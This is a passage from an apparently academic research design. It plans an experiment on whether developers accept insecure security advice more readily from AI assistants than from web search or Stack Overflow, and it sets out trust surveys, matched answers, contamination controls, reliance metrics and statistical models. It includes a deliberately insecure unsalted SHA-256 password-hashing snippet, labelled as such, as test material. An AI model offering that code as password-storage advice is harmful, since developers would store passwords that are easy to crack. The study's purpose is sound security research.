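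Totals for recent months are approximate. In August 2026, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gave 3,314 questions for December 2025, but Cornelißen's later query gave 4,166. Yearly totals also fell, from 1,336,266 questions in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025.

Neither set of figures measures how many people still read the site. As PPC Land notes, reading was always the larger part of its use, and roughly 24 million old questions are still there. A developer can find a thread from 2013 about hashing passwords, but with so few people posting, the thread is probably less likely to get a newer answer or a warning that the number of hashing rounds is now too low.

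### Trust in AI answers

Survey figures on trust depend heavily on the question asked. In 2025, 33% of developers said they trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). Stack Overflow (2026) announced that more than 87% had some level of trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before.

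Most of that apparent jump probably comes from new answer options. The 2026 survey asked 14,304 people how much they trust AI output as part of their work:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
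| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% is the total for all answers that express any trust, including trust for low-risk tasks only. Someone who would have said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy could easily choose one of these answers in 2026, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether trust rose.

The most popular answer is more informative, because it makes trust depend on how easily a developer can check the output. Developers can easily test whether a login page works, but that test doesn't show whether the stored passwords would survive a theft of the database. A successful login may still make them feel that they have verified the code, so developers who gave this answer could trust insecure password advice while following their own rule.

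In the same survey, 93% said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources. Stack Overflow also surveyed its users in February 2026, in research designed with OpenAI, and found that people learning with AI used traditional online resources to check what it told them. Both results suggest that developers want to check AI answers against other sources. They don't show how often people open the links, or whether they would for a snippet that already runs.

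### What self-reports can and cannot show

Interviews are the best of these sources for learning developers' reasons. Researchers learned from them that developers distrust AI on security mainly because they have seen it make ordinary mistakes, which counting submitted passwords would not have revealed. Surveys are better for identifying common habits, such as using search and AI together, because thousands of people answer them. Both can also suggest explanations to test in experiments.

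Developers' self-reports are much less reliable on how carefully they check advice. Klemmer and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they validated AI-generated code, or kept quiet about using assistants against company rules. Many participants also called themselves sceptical and worried that other developers would trust AI blindly, but some of those developers would presumably call themselves sceptical too if interviewed.

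Self-reports are especially weak evidence of what people do under a deadline, when checking uses up limited time. In Acar's experiment, for example, one participant called a Stack Overflow snippet "a very bad idea" and used it anyway.

For the same reason, self-reports can't provide estimates of a and b. A developer who reports low trust could have a high b, if they look for mistakes and find them, or a low b, if they check only whether the code runs. Their distrust could also lower a, if it leads them to reject good advice.

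### Three predictions

The interviews and surveys suggest reasons why developers might be either more or less willing to accept the same advice when it comes from an AI assistant.

One prediction is that developers will check AI answers less because there is no rival answer on the page. Cornelißen advises teams to double-check version-specific answers from agents because those answers lack the date and comments of a Stack Overflow thread. If the effect comes from the content on the page, developers should fix insecure code more often after reading it in a full thread than after getting it from a chatbot. The difference should disappear when the thread contains only that one answer and no comments.

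Developers might instead check AI answers more, because they expect mistakes. Those who think of the assistant as a junior colleague have a reason to be wary, and the Microsoft engineers in Butler's experiment rated identical code as less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it. But developers mostly describe mistakes in how code works, and mostly check for those. An AI label should therefore help people catch bugs that stop the program from working, but help them little or not at all to notice a weak hash or a fixed salt. An experiment that planted only security mistakes could miss the extra checking.

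The third prediction is that if developers using AI leave security until they review the finished code, a tight deadline should hurt them more than people reading Stack Overflow, because review is the step they are most likely to cut short. With the same insecure advice in both sources, a tight deadline should lower b more for the AI assistant than for Stack Overflow. If b falls equally for both, developers were probably already leaving security until last before AI assistants arrived.

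## Choosing conditions, advice and tasks for a new experiment

A single experiment with two parts could measure both the access effect and the source effect. In part one, researchers give each developer a source and let them find their own advice. In part two, every developer receives advice written by the researchers, and only its apparent origin differs.

If both parts use the same kind of participants, tasks and scoring, researchers can check one part against the other. The logs from part one give s, the share of the advice people found that was secure, for each source. Part two gives a and b. These three numbers predict how often each group in part one should write secure code. If the prediction for Stack Overflow is 60% and the group manages only 45%, the gap must come from chance or from something part two leaves out, such as people running out of time before they found a usable answer.

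Each participant should complete only one part of the experiment, because a developer who has just stored a password in one part already knows something about password storage when starting the other.

### Part one: a different source for each group

Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four conditions.

| Condition | What participants can use | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
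| AI assistant | A chatbot and the pages it cites | The newest source |
| Web search | Links without AI answers, and the pages they lead to | The usual way of looking things up before AI assistants |
| Stack Overflow | Only that site's questions and answers | Allows comparison with Acar's experiment |
| Free choice | Anything, including AI summaries and coding agents | Shows what developers do without restrictions |

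The main comparison is between the AI assistant and web search. The search group can also open Stack Overflow threads, because real searches lead there. Comparing the search group with the Stack Overflow group shows what the rest of the web adds. The free-choice group is a check on whether the restrictions affect the other three groups. If it writes much better code than all of them, the restrictions are probably holding people back, and the other results are weaker evidence about ordinary work.

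A within-subjects design would need fewer people, but participants may carry ideas over from one condition to the next. For their 2026 privacy study, Horstmann, Naiakshina and colleagues had planned to give each developer a different scenario for each source, but switched to a single scenario after people in the pilot carried ideas between scenarios. Even with one scenario, the order of the sources may have mattered. Developers who searched the web before using ChatGPT added an average of 2.4 new points to their notes from the web, while those who had already used ChatGPT added 1.2. With 15 people per group, this gap could be due to chance, but giving each participant only one source avoids the problem.

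### Part two: the same advice in three formats

In part two, participants work on four short tasks with a help panel beside the editor. They type a question into the panel and receive one prepared answer. A third of participants see it as a chatbot's reply, a third as a tutorial they open from a search results page, and a third as an answer in a Stack Overflow thread. Each answer has a secure and an insecure version, which makes six combinations of source and version.

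Each participant sees answers in only one format, because switching between formats would reveal what the study compares. Everyone gets two secure and two insecure answers, in random order, because a source that was always wrong would make participants suspicious.

Participants can't ask the panel follow-up questions, which keeps the advice constant but means part two can't measure the effect of conversation. Part one allows conversation, so conversation can contribute to the access effect in that part.

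### A matched answer about storing passwords

Suppose the task is to write two Python functions for a small web application. One turns a new password into something the database can store, and the other checks a password at login. The secure answer reads:

> Hash the password when the user signs up and save only the hash. When they log in, check what they typed against it. bcrypt works well for this and only takes a few lines.

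```python
import bcrypt

def make_record(password):
    data = password.encode("utf-8")
    return bcrypt.hashpw(data, bcrypt.gensalt())

def check_record(password, record):
    data = password.encode("utf-8")
    return bcrypt.checkpw(data, record)
```

The insecure answer replaces "bcrypt" with "SHA-256" in the text and uses this code:

```python
import hashlib

def make_record(password):
    data = password.encode("utf-8")
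    return hashlib.sha256(data).digest()

def check_record(password, record):
    data = password.encode("utf-8")
    return hashlib.sha256(data).digest() == record
```

Both versions have 37 words of text, seven lines of code, and the same function names and tone. Both work and pass a login test. The bcrypt version earns six points on the seven-point security score, while the SHA-256 version earns two because it has no salt and runs the hash only once.

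The insecure version of the advice is believable as either a Q&A post or an AI assistant's answer. In the laboratory study by Yardim and colleagues, one student copied unsalted SHA-256 code from a Stack Overflow thread and another got such code from ChatGPT.

That study also shows how the match could fail. Some students gave up on bcrypt because they couldn't import the library, whereas SHA-256 comes with the language. If this happened in the new experiment, the secure advice would look harder to follow for reasons unrelated to trust. Researchers should install bcrypt in advance and make the database column long enough for either hash.

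The three formats present the same text and code in different surroundings. The chatbot's reply appears under the participant's own question. The Stack Overflow answer appears under a short question about storing passwords, with no other answers. The tutorial is on an invented website, because a known name such as OWASP would bring its own reputation. The tutorial is the top search result, and the links below it lead to pages about forms and sessions that contain no password code.

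Chatbots and Stack Overflow users tend to write differently, so if researchers use the same tone in both conditions, an answer that sounds like ChatGPT may seem odd in a Stack Overflow thread. They can test for this by showing the text without its surroundings to a few dozen other developers, asking where it came from, and rewriting it until the guesses are split roughly evenly between the two sources.

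One matched answer would also be too little to support a general claim, because some developers will already know that SHA-256 is a poor choice for passwords. The other three tasks need their own pairs.

### Votes and dates

Votes and dates are part of Stack Overflow's usual appearance, but they also give readers information about the particular answer, so it is best to test the thread both with and without them. The main comparison is between the chatbot's reply and a saved copy of the thread with no votes, date or reputation points. An additional group sees the same thread with all three. The difference in results between the chatbot's reply and the plain thread is the source effect in the strict sense, although it includes the effect of the page's layout. The difference between the two threads is the effect of the site's cues. The sum of these two differences is the effect of replacing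 the chatbot's reply with a thread closer to what developers normally see.

The secure and insecure answers should have the same cues, so that the cues don't reveal which answer is secure. This is fairly realistic, because Chen's team found that votes were not a reliable guide to security. A score of 45 would suit both answers, since it is between the medians that Acar's team found for threads with insecure and secure code.

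The date is harder to choose, because an old date gives readers good reason to doubt security advice. A date from last month would avoid this but would be unusual now that the site gets so few new questions. A date in 2014, when new questions peaked, is more typical. It may make people warier of the thread, but that wariness is part of the effect the additional group should measure.

Comments should stay out of both threads, because a warning about SHA-256 would change the content.

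A list of search results has to put some page first, so researchers can't remove position as a cue. They could vary the tutorial's position in a later experiment.

### Keeping the sources apart

Contamination is mainly a problem for part one. Earlier experiments excluded a tenth or more of their participants for breaking the rules about tools, and many breaches may have gone unnoticed. Participants in the free-choice group may mix sources, but those in the other three groups must be kept from doing so. Every way of preventing this makes the setting less realistic.

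| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen search index | AI summaries, and results that change during the study | Cruder ranking than Google's, and no new pages |
| Filtering proxy | Visits to AI services and other forbidden sites | Broken pages and visible blocks |
| Recorded virtual machine | AI in the participant's usual editor | Unfamiliar editor settings, and the feeling of being watched |
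| Researchers' own chat window | Unrecorded prompts and unannounced model changes | No saved preferences or memory of earlier projects |
| Supervised laboratory | Phones, tablets and second computers | An artificial setting, and participants from one area only |

Researchers can build a frozen index by collecting searches from pilot participants, saving the pages that the results lead to, and running their own search engine over the saved pages. Saving only the results for each pilot search wouldn't be enough, because people phrase their searches differently. In Fischer's 2021 study, 192 developers typed 274 different searches for three small tasks. The Stack Overflow group can use the same engine, restricted to that site, so that neither group has a better search tool.

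The frozen index is the better choice for the main experiment because its search results stay the same during recruitment, and researchers can check the security of each saved page once and reuse that assessment for everyone who opens it. A live search engine behind a proxy that removes the AI summaries would be more realistic and easier to set up, but its results could change, and the proxy might stop recognising the summaries if Google redesigned its page.

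Neither method removes AI-written text from ordinary web pages. Researchers could save only pages from before ChatGPT came out, but then the search group would get older advice than the chatbot group. They would do better to keep pages with AI-written text and call the condition "web search without AI answers", which doesn't imply that people wrote every page.

**Assistants that search the web.** An assistant may read a Stack Overflow thread and repeat its code. Turning off web search would separate the two sources, but the access effect is supposed to include everything a source offers, and web search is a normal feature of current assistants. A compromise is to let the assistant search the same frozen index. Participants can open the pages it cites but can't run their own searches. Researchers can then see from the log which passages the assistant retrieved and whether the participant copied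 code from its reply or from the cited page.

**AI in editors.** Many editors have AI features that can complete code or run an agent. Mousavi and colleagues dealt with this by having participants work on remote virtual machines, with one copy of the editor that included Copilot and another that didn't. Part one can use the same kind of machine, with all AI features removed from the editor except in the free-choice group. The chatbot group will then have no AI code completion, so its results will reflect the chatbot alone.

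A virtual machine records only what happens inside it, so it misses anything participants do on a second device. Mousavi's participants connected from their own computers, where they could presumably also have opened another browser. In a laboratory, researchers can notice such activity. When one of Yardim's students opened ChatGPT on a tablet, the researchers asked for all activity to take place on the recorded screen.

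For remote participants, researchers can block copying and pasting between the virtual machine and the participant's computer but allow it inside the machine. Participants can then still paste from Stack Overflow, but anyone using a forbidden chatbot on their own computer has to retype its code. A long function typed without pauses or corrections is easy to spot in a recording. However, participants also lose access to their own notes and old code, which some would normally use.

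Yardim's instructions allowed any source on the internet, but some students still thought AI was forbidden, so each group needs an explicit list of what it may use. At the end, researchers can ask whether participants used anything else. To encourage honest answers, they can first promise that the answer won't affect payment.

### Recording prompts and fixing the model

Mousavi's team could recover the chat histories of only 38 of their 44 participants, because Copilot didn't keep a conversation after someone closed it. Prompts typed directly into the code weren't in the chat history, so the team had to read them off the screen recordings. In a new experiment, researchers can save every message on arrival if it passes through their server. Web traffic should also pass through the server, because participants can delete their browser history, as one student did after finishing the task in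 the 2018 password study by Naiakshina and colleagues.

Researchers should specify an exact model version for the AI condition, not just a product name such as "ChatGPT", because companies change the model behind a product. They should also keep the model's settings, hidden instructions and search tool unchanged until the last participant has finished. Egli and Balebako fix such settings in their framework for comparing human and AI code, and save each output with its time and identifying number. They also warn that a model can still give different answers to the same request, so two people with the same question in part one may receive different advice, as they would in ordinary use. Part two avoids this problem because it uses prepared answers.

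A company may later withdraw the chosen version, and then nobody could repeat the experiment exactly. An open-weight model, which researchers can download and keep, would solve this, but participants may be less familiar with it and it may give worse advice than the leading commercial models. A leading commercial model is the better choice for part one, because that part should measure the effect of access to a tool that developers actually use.

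Researchers can also update part of the result without new participants by sending the original participants' first prompts to newer models and checking the security of the replies, which gives a new estimate of s. This works less well for later prompts, because participants wrote them in response to the old model's answers. The values of a and b may stay accurate for longer, since they describe what developers do with advice, but they can change as people get used to AI or as its mistakes become harder to see.

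### Agents that write the code

With a chatbot, search engine or Q&A thread, a developer asks a question, reads the answer and decides whether to use it. An agent can combine these steps. A developer who asks an agent for a registration page may get finished code that already stores passwords, without having asked how to store them or read that part of the code.

Developers have to add code from a thread to their project themselves, but an agent's code often goes in unless they reject or remove it. Higher uptake from an agent could therefore reflect convenience rather than trust. If the developer never looks at the password function, a and b show only whether the agent's choice was still there at the end.

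Agents therefore belong in the free-choice group in part one, where the recording can show whether participants opened the changed file before submitting it. In part two, researchers could add a group that receives the matched password code as an agent's edit, already in the project, with a button to undo it. Comparing this group with the chatbot group would show the effect of delivering the same AI advice as a finished change. Stack Overflow has no equivalent condition because a thread can't edit a file. Another group could receive the same edit but be told that a human colleague made it, to test whether attributing it to an AI matters.

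### Choosing the tasks

Every task needs a secure and an insecure solution that both work, as Acar's tasks had. The insecure solution should contain a mistake that some developers notice and others miss. In Mousavi's experiment, nobody checked that the server's certificate carried the right name, so this check couldn't show any difference between the conditions.

Password storage meets both requirements. A second task could be to connect to a company server whose certificate Python doesn't recognise. The secure answer sets Python to trust the company's certificate file, while the insecure one turns certificate checks off. With the Requests library, the two versions differ in a single setting, but turning the checks off also makes Python print a warning. Researchers would have to hide this warning so that participants couldn't use it to identify the insecure version. The remaining tasks could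 be encrypting a file and searching a database with text typed by a user.

Part one can use the same four tasks in one unfinished web application. The application should already run, because many of Yardim's students got stuck on the old Java setup and never reached the password code. Before recruiting participants, researchers should confirm that every source contains a secure solution to every task.

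Piloting will probably show that the tasks take longer than expected. In the Gemini experiment, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, the first pilot participant needed about two and a half hours. The researchers removed one of the five subtasks to bring the time closer to two hours, but participants in the main study still took an average of 144 minutes.

Participants in this experiment have to write code rather than review it, because a reviewer never decides whether to copy an answer into their own program. *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, by Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, tested code review with freelancers and an insecure password-storage snippet. Reviewing took less time than programming and gave similar results on security awareness and the effect of asking for security, according to *Lessons Learned in Five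 Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022). But *Write, Read, or Fix?* (2024), a study of Python programmers doing encryption tasks, found that reading or fixing code was less effective as a study task than writing it.

### Whether to mention security

Asking participants to write secure code had a large effect in the password-storage studies. If nobody in part one is asked to, most participants may ignore security whichever source they use. If everyone is asked to, the experiment can't show whether an assistant offers secure code to people who didn't request it.

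Researchers should therefore give the request to a randomly chosen half of each group in part one. They can reuse Yardim's wording, "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely," and adapt it for the other tasks. They can still use all participants to estimate the average difference between sources and also see whether that difference depends on the request.

Part two shouldn't mention security. It is meant to measure how people normally check advice, and asking them for secure code would encourage them to look for mistakes. Participants will still see secure methods in the prepared answers.

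### Deception and debriefing

If participants know that the experiment compares AI with other sources, they may behave differently or leave. In the Gemini experiment's pilot, one person withdrew after learning that they were in the group without AI. The researchers then told participants only that the study was about programming behaviour in a web application. The new experiment can use a similar description and still disclose the recording, the working time and that it is research. Posing as a company is unnecessary, since Danilova's replication found that freelancers behaved much the same when they knew it was a study.

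The surveys can also reveal the study's purpose. In Yardim's pilot, a student opened the closing survey before doing the task and read its questions about security. Researchers should lock the closing survey until the participant submits the code, and ask about AI habits only after that.

Part two involves more serious deception because participants receive bad advice and are misled about where it came from. It therefore needs an ethics review and a full debriefing. Researchers should tell participants which answers were insecure, explain why, and give them the secure versions, since someone might otherwise reuse the SHA-256 code in a real project. The researchers should also disclose that they wrote every answer and allow participants to withdraw their data.

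Most students in the 2018 study weren't bothered by the deception, and a majority said they had learned a lot. Some felt unfairly judged because they would have stored the passwords securely if asked. The researchers explained in person that the students weren't at fault, and no bad feelings seemed to remain. Freelancers working online can close the window before reading such an explanation, so it should appear right after they submit their code and again in a message.

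Debriefing participants immediately is worth the risk that they will tell others about the study, which could lead later recruits to look out for bad advice. Waiting until recruitment ends would prevent this, but it could leave people with insecure code for months.

### Students, freelancers and employees

Students are cheap to recruit, but too few may take part. The 2018 study offered €100 at a university with about 1,600 computer science students. Only 82 filled in the first questionnaire, and the final sample was 40.

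Employees are harder to find and cost more. *Sorry for bugging you so much (2025)*, a laboratory study of developers and privacy, paid each of its 30 participants €315. The researchers recruited through former participants, classified ads and personal contacts, and stopped when nobody else signed up.

Freelancers are the most practical choice for the main sample. In *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies*, Kaur, Amft and colleagues (2022) surveyed 706 people from six sources, including students, app developers and online platforms. They recommend the freelance marketplace Upwork for practical coding studies. Their data are self-reported and predate ChatGPT, but recent studies confirm that Upwork can supply enough developers. In the Gemini experiment, 2,138 Upwork freelancers were invited, 189 finished and 159 provided usable data, or about one usable participant for every 13 invitations.

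Many people on such platforms also have ordinary jobs. In the 2026 privacy study, which recruited through Upwork, 14 of the 30 participants worked full time and only 7 were self-employed. A sample of "freelancers" may therefore differ less from employed developers than the name suggests.

Naiakshina and colleagues found that company developers chose more secure password storage than students or freelancers did. But all three groups did better when the task mentioned security, and both company developers and students did better with a framework that supported secure storage. An experiment with freelancers may therefore give a good estimate of the difference between two conditions, even if it underestimates the overall level of security.

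Those results concern security requests and frameworks, and may not apply to the source effect. A student who learned programming with a chatbot may read its answers differently from someone who has used Stack Overflow for ten years. *From Preventive to Reactive* offers a useful way to group participants: those who began their careers before AI tools were widely available, those who trained before that but started work as the tools spread, and those who trained and started work with AI. Researchers can randomise separately within each group, so that no condition ends up with most of the people who learned with AI. They could also have a smaller sample of company employees do part two, to test whether employees react to the source as freelancers do.

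Participants also have to be able to program. Kaur and colleagues cite a test in which 42% of people who claimed programming skills on the platform Clickworker did not meet the researchers' criteria. Naiakshina and colleagues recommend six of the 16 screening questions they tested. An AI assistant could probably answer such questions now, so participants should answer them inside the recorded virtual machine with the internet turned off.

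### In a laboratory or online

Ryan, Stol and Roedig (2023) reviewed 16 studies that gave participants coding-related tasks in *Studying Secure Coding in the Laboratory*. They recommend running studies online, where recruiting is easier, unless the study needs special hardware or measurements such as eye tracking. For this experiment, most participants can work remotely on the virtual machines. A smaller group can do part one in a laboratory, where researchers can see whether anyone uses a second device. If the web search group does noticeably better online than in the laboratory, some of its remote members may have used AI, although the two samples could also differ in skill.

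Ryan and colleagues note that analysing a screen recording takes two to three times as long as the recording itself, so recordings of 200 people working two hours each would take 800 to 1,200 hours to analyse. Researchers can instead log every participant's searches, prompts and pasted code automatically. They can then watch the full recordings of a few randomly chosen people in each condition, and of anyone whose log shows a large block of code with no recorded source.

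## Measuring outcomes, sample size and analysis

Each assigned task has one of three outcomes: functional and secure, functional but insecure, or not functional. A missing submission should count as not functional. The main result should be the share of all assigned tasks that end up functional and secure. In part two of the experiment, where the researchers write the advice, this share estimates *a* for tasks with secure advice and *b* for tasks with insecure advice.

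These shares don't show how a program came to be secure. The developer may have copied secure advice, repaired insecure advice, or ignored the advice and relied on memory. Researchers therefore also need to measure uptake.

### Measuring uptake

Perry and colleagues logged each time a participant copied an answer from the AI window into the editor. This log misses participants who retyped the code or took only the idea, and it doesn't show what participants changed after pasting. The team therefore also measured how much each submission differed from the most similar AI answer, and found that 87% of secure submissions had needed significant edits.

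Li and colleagues compared participants' code with the advice in two ways. Their line-by-line comparison counted only identical lines, so it mainly detected copying and pasting. They also used JPlag, a plagiarism checker that recognises code with the same structure but different variable names. With each method, they calculated the share of the participant's code that matched the advice and the share of the advice that appeared in the participant's code. These shares can differ widely. For example, if a 100-line program contains a whole seven-line snippet, the participant has used all of the advice, but only 7% of the program comes from it.

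Similarity is a poor measure for security advice, though. The bcrypt and SHA-256 answers in the previous section share four of their seven lines. Someone who receives the SHA-256 answer and changes it into the bcrypt one has completely fixed the insecure advice, but the result still matches 57% of it.

Researchers can measure uptake better by marking the security-relevant lines of each prepared answer in advance and recording whether the final program uses the same method. For the password task, uptake of the insecure answer would mean that the program hashes passwords with plain SHA-256. Some participants would have done this without the advice. Those who received the bcrypt answer provide a rough baseline for how many, because any plain SHA-256 in their programs came from somewhere else. This baseline is probably too low, since the bcrypt answer will have steered some people away from SHA-256.

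### Trust and appropriate reliance

A trust questionnaire would be much cheaper than measuring uptake, but it would record people's attitudes rather than their behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and argues that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. For example, someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Oh and colleagues found a similar mismatch among developers.

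Uptake gives a more direct measure:

appropriate reliance = uptake of secure advice − uptake of insecure advice

A developer who takes up all the advice scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one who takes up none of it. Only a developer who takes up all the secure advice and none of the insecure advice scores 1. In terms of the earlier formula, this score is roughly a + b − 1, not a − b, which is largest for people who copy everything.

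Researchers should report the two uptake rates as well as the difference between them. Developers who follow 90% of secure advice and 60% of insecure advice score 0.3, the same as developers who follow 40% and 10%, but they put six times as much of the insecure advice into their programs. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), earlier research often measured the two rates separately.

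*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of reliance on correct advice by the rate of reliance on wrong advice. People who use hardly any advice can get a misleadingly high ratio. Someone who relies on 10% of correct advice and 2% of wrong advice has a ratio of 5, while someone who relies on 90% and 30% has a ratio of 3.

That paper's rates also cover only cases where the advice conflicts with an answer the person has already given. Developers who look up how to store a password usually have no earlier answer, and asking for one would change how they work. Li's team asked for a first attempt partly because, in pilot tests without one, many participants copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the question.

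### Checking and confidence

If b is low, developers may not have looked at the insecure lines, or they may have looked and seen nothing wrong. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers can log the time between the answer's appearance and the first paste, any edits to the security-relevant lines, and, in part one, whether the developer looked up the method elsewhere. A developer who pastes the SHA-256 answer after three seconds has hardly examined it, while one who reads a page about SHA-256 and then submits the code anyway probably lacks the knowledge to reject it.

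To measure confidence, researchers can ask participants how many of their four solutions they think are secure. They have to ask this after the last task because the question would draw attention to security. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) subtracts the actual number from the estimate, so a participant who says three but has only one secure solution scores +2.

Groups with less secure code will look more overconfident even if everyone gives the same estimate of their code's security, so it is fairer to compare people whose code is equally insecure. Perry and colleagues did this for their encryption task. Among people with insecure solutions, those with AI rated the security of their solutions at 3.5 on average, and those without it at 2.0. However, only two people in the control group had insecure solutions, according to the paper's results table.

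Participants' confidence can also be partly accurate. Acar and colleagues asked participants whether they had solved each task correctly and compared their answers with the researchers' scoring. Agreement was 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### Scoring the code

Two raters should independently score every program against requirements that the researchers set before seeing any submissions. Perry's team read all the solutions first, then listed the mistakes and ranked them by severity. This catches unexpected mistakes, but it also lets researchers decide what separates "partly secure" from "insecure" after seeing each group's results. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* used five weaknesses chosen in advance. A new experiment could also choose weaknesses in advance for its main result and report any unexpected mistakes separately.

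Raters shouldn't know which source a participant used. In part two, the prepared code is the same for every source, so it reveals little. In part one, long explanatory comments may reveal that a participant used a chatbot, so someone else should remove comments and standardise the layout before the raters see the code. To test the blinding, raters can guess the source of each program. If they are right more often than expected by chance, the blinding has failed.

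Researchers should report how well the raters agreed before they discussed their differences. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which Acar's team also used for confidence:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 80% of programs secure, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69. Kappa for Perry's raters ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 for security and was lowest on the message-signing task.

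Static analysers are a useful cross-check. The Gemini researchers ran two of them, Bandit and SonarQube, after the manual review to check for anything they had missed. An analyser can't replace the raters for password storage, because SHA-256 is a sound choice for many other purposes, and whether using it is a mistake depends on what the program is hashing. When Egli and Balebako tested their automated framework, the analyser flagged so few security problems that they couldn't draw firm conclusions about security.

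### Code that doesn't work

Many researchers score security only for functional code. Egli and Balebako recommend checking functionality first, which in their test left 2,615 of 3,900 planned programs. A program that stores nothing can't store passwords insecurely, so excluding it seems sensible, but the comparison between sources is then no longer randomized, because the source affects who gets a program to work.

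The table shows an invented example with 100 developers in each group. Half of them can get the program working with either source, and their programs are equally secure whichever source they use.

| Developers who get working code | Number | Secure with the chatbot | Secure with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| With either source | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Only with the chatbot | 30 | 12 | – |
| With neither source | 20 | – | – |

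Among all 100 developers, 52 write a functional, secure program with the chatbot and 40 do with web search. Among functional programs alone, however, 65% are secure in the chatbot group (52 of 80) and 80% in the search group (40 of 50). Nobody writes less secure code with the chatbot. Its percentage is 15 points lower only because it also helps weaker programmers to finish.

*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) describes the same problem in research on discrimination. In one experiment, officials received identical emails from senders with different names, and the researchers rated the friendliness of the replies. Some officials answered only one kind of sender, so the replies to each kind of sender came from different kinds of officials. Coppock writes that analyzing only the officials who replied "de-randomizes" the experiment.

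One of Coppock's remedies is to count an unsent reply as "not friendly", which corresponds to counting broken code as "not functional and secure". In the reanalysis, this changed a non-significant 3.5-point drop in friendliness into a significant drop of about 6 points. But the new outcome combines two effects, so a source can score well just by producing more working code. Readers therefore need to see all three categories, as in the recount of the 2016 Android study.

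Another remedy is to calculate the best and worst cases for people who would finish under either condition. In the Gemini experiment, 34 of 41 functional solutions with free Gemini stored passwords securely, compared with 28 of 47 without AI. Suppose that everyone who finished with Gemini would also have finished without it. Then about six people in the group without AI would not have finished with Gemini. Excluding them leaves 28 of 41 secure solutions if all six wrote insecure code, or 22 of 41 if all six wrote secure code. Gemini's advantage is then between 15 and 29 percentage points, before allowing for chance.

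That assumption is doubtful, because Gemini probably helped some people to finish. Without that assumption, the limits can be too wide to be useful. In Coppock's example, they ran from −66 to +65 points.

The same calculation applies to people who drop out. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 85% of participants completed the versions with a briefing on manipulation strategies, compared with 92% for the versions without one. The researchers assumed that a briefing could only make people less likely to finish, and their main results stayed above zero even in the worst case.

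### Participants who use the wrong source

Excluding people who break the rules causes a similar problem. Suppose some developers in the search group get stuck and secretly ask ChatGPT. If the researchers remove them, the remaining group has a higher proportion of people who could manage without it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that such exclusions distort the estimated effect.

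The Gemini researchers and Li's team both made such exclusions. Li's team removed 78 of 251 people after the task, some of them for leaving the full-screen page for more than two seconds. People who received code without comments may have been more likely to leave and look something up, so this rule could have removed different kinds of people from the two groups.

The first result in any report should compare everyone by the group to which the researchers assigned them, whichever source they used. People who switch sources shrink the measured difference by making the groups more alike. If 95% of the chatbot group use a chatbot but 10% of the search group do too, the difference in use is only 85 percentage points. A 10-point gap in secure code would then suggest an effect of 10 / 0.85 ≈ 12 points among people who follow their assignment.

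That correction assumes that assignment affects security only through chatbot use. Telling people not to use AI might also make them more careful, or annoy them. Researchers should therefore report the corrected figure after the uncorrected one.

Checks on whether participants noticed the source need the same caution. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) discusses an experiment that taught people to spot false news. About 82% passed each of three comprehension questions, but only 66% passed all three, so who counts as having understood depends on which checks are used. The paper's method estimates the effect on people who actually engaged, but it needs at least three separate checks whose errors are unrelated, so one question at the end about where the advice came from would not be enough.

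### The statistical model

Each participant in part two completes four tasks, so the analysis has to allow for some people and some tasks doing better than others. A mixed logistic model does this. For the comparison between the chatbot and the plain Stack Overflow thread, it is

log-odds(Y = 1) = β0 + β1·C + β2·S + β3·C·S + participant + task

Here C is 1 for the chatbot and 0 for the thread, and S is 1 for secure advice and 0 for insecure advice. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). The participant term varies randomly from person to person. With only four tasks, it is safer to give each task its own fixed coefficient, though the conclusions then apply only to those tasks. The task term matters, since the choice of exercise explained much more of the variation in correctness than the choice of AI model did in Egli and Balebako's test.

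Researchers can fit the model twice, once with Y as functional and secure code and once with Y as uptake.

| Coefficient | Y is functional and secure code | Y is uptake |
|---|---|---|
| β1 | Source effect on b | Whether people take up more insecure advice from the chatbot |
| β1 + β3 | Source effect on a | Whether people take up more secure advice from the chatbot |
| β2 | Effect of secure rather than insecure advice in the thread | How selective readers of the thread are |
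| β3 | Whether the quality of the advice matters more with the chatbot | Whether reliance is more appropriate with the chatbot |

If people copy the chatbot more readily regardless of the answer's content, b falls and a rises, so in the model for secure code β1 is negative and β1 + β3 is positive. General suspicion of the chatbot would reverse both signs. In an analysis that left out S and the interaction, these opposite changes could cancel out and show no effect.

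The coefficients also need to be converted to percentages, because a β1 of −0.81 could mean a fall from 20% to 10% or from 50% to 31%. Appropriate reliance is a difference between percentages, and an interaction in log-odds can shrink or vanish when expressed in percentage points.

For part one, the model is the same except that S indicates whether the participant was asked for secure code. β1 is then the effect of access without that request, and β3 is how much the request changes the effect.

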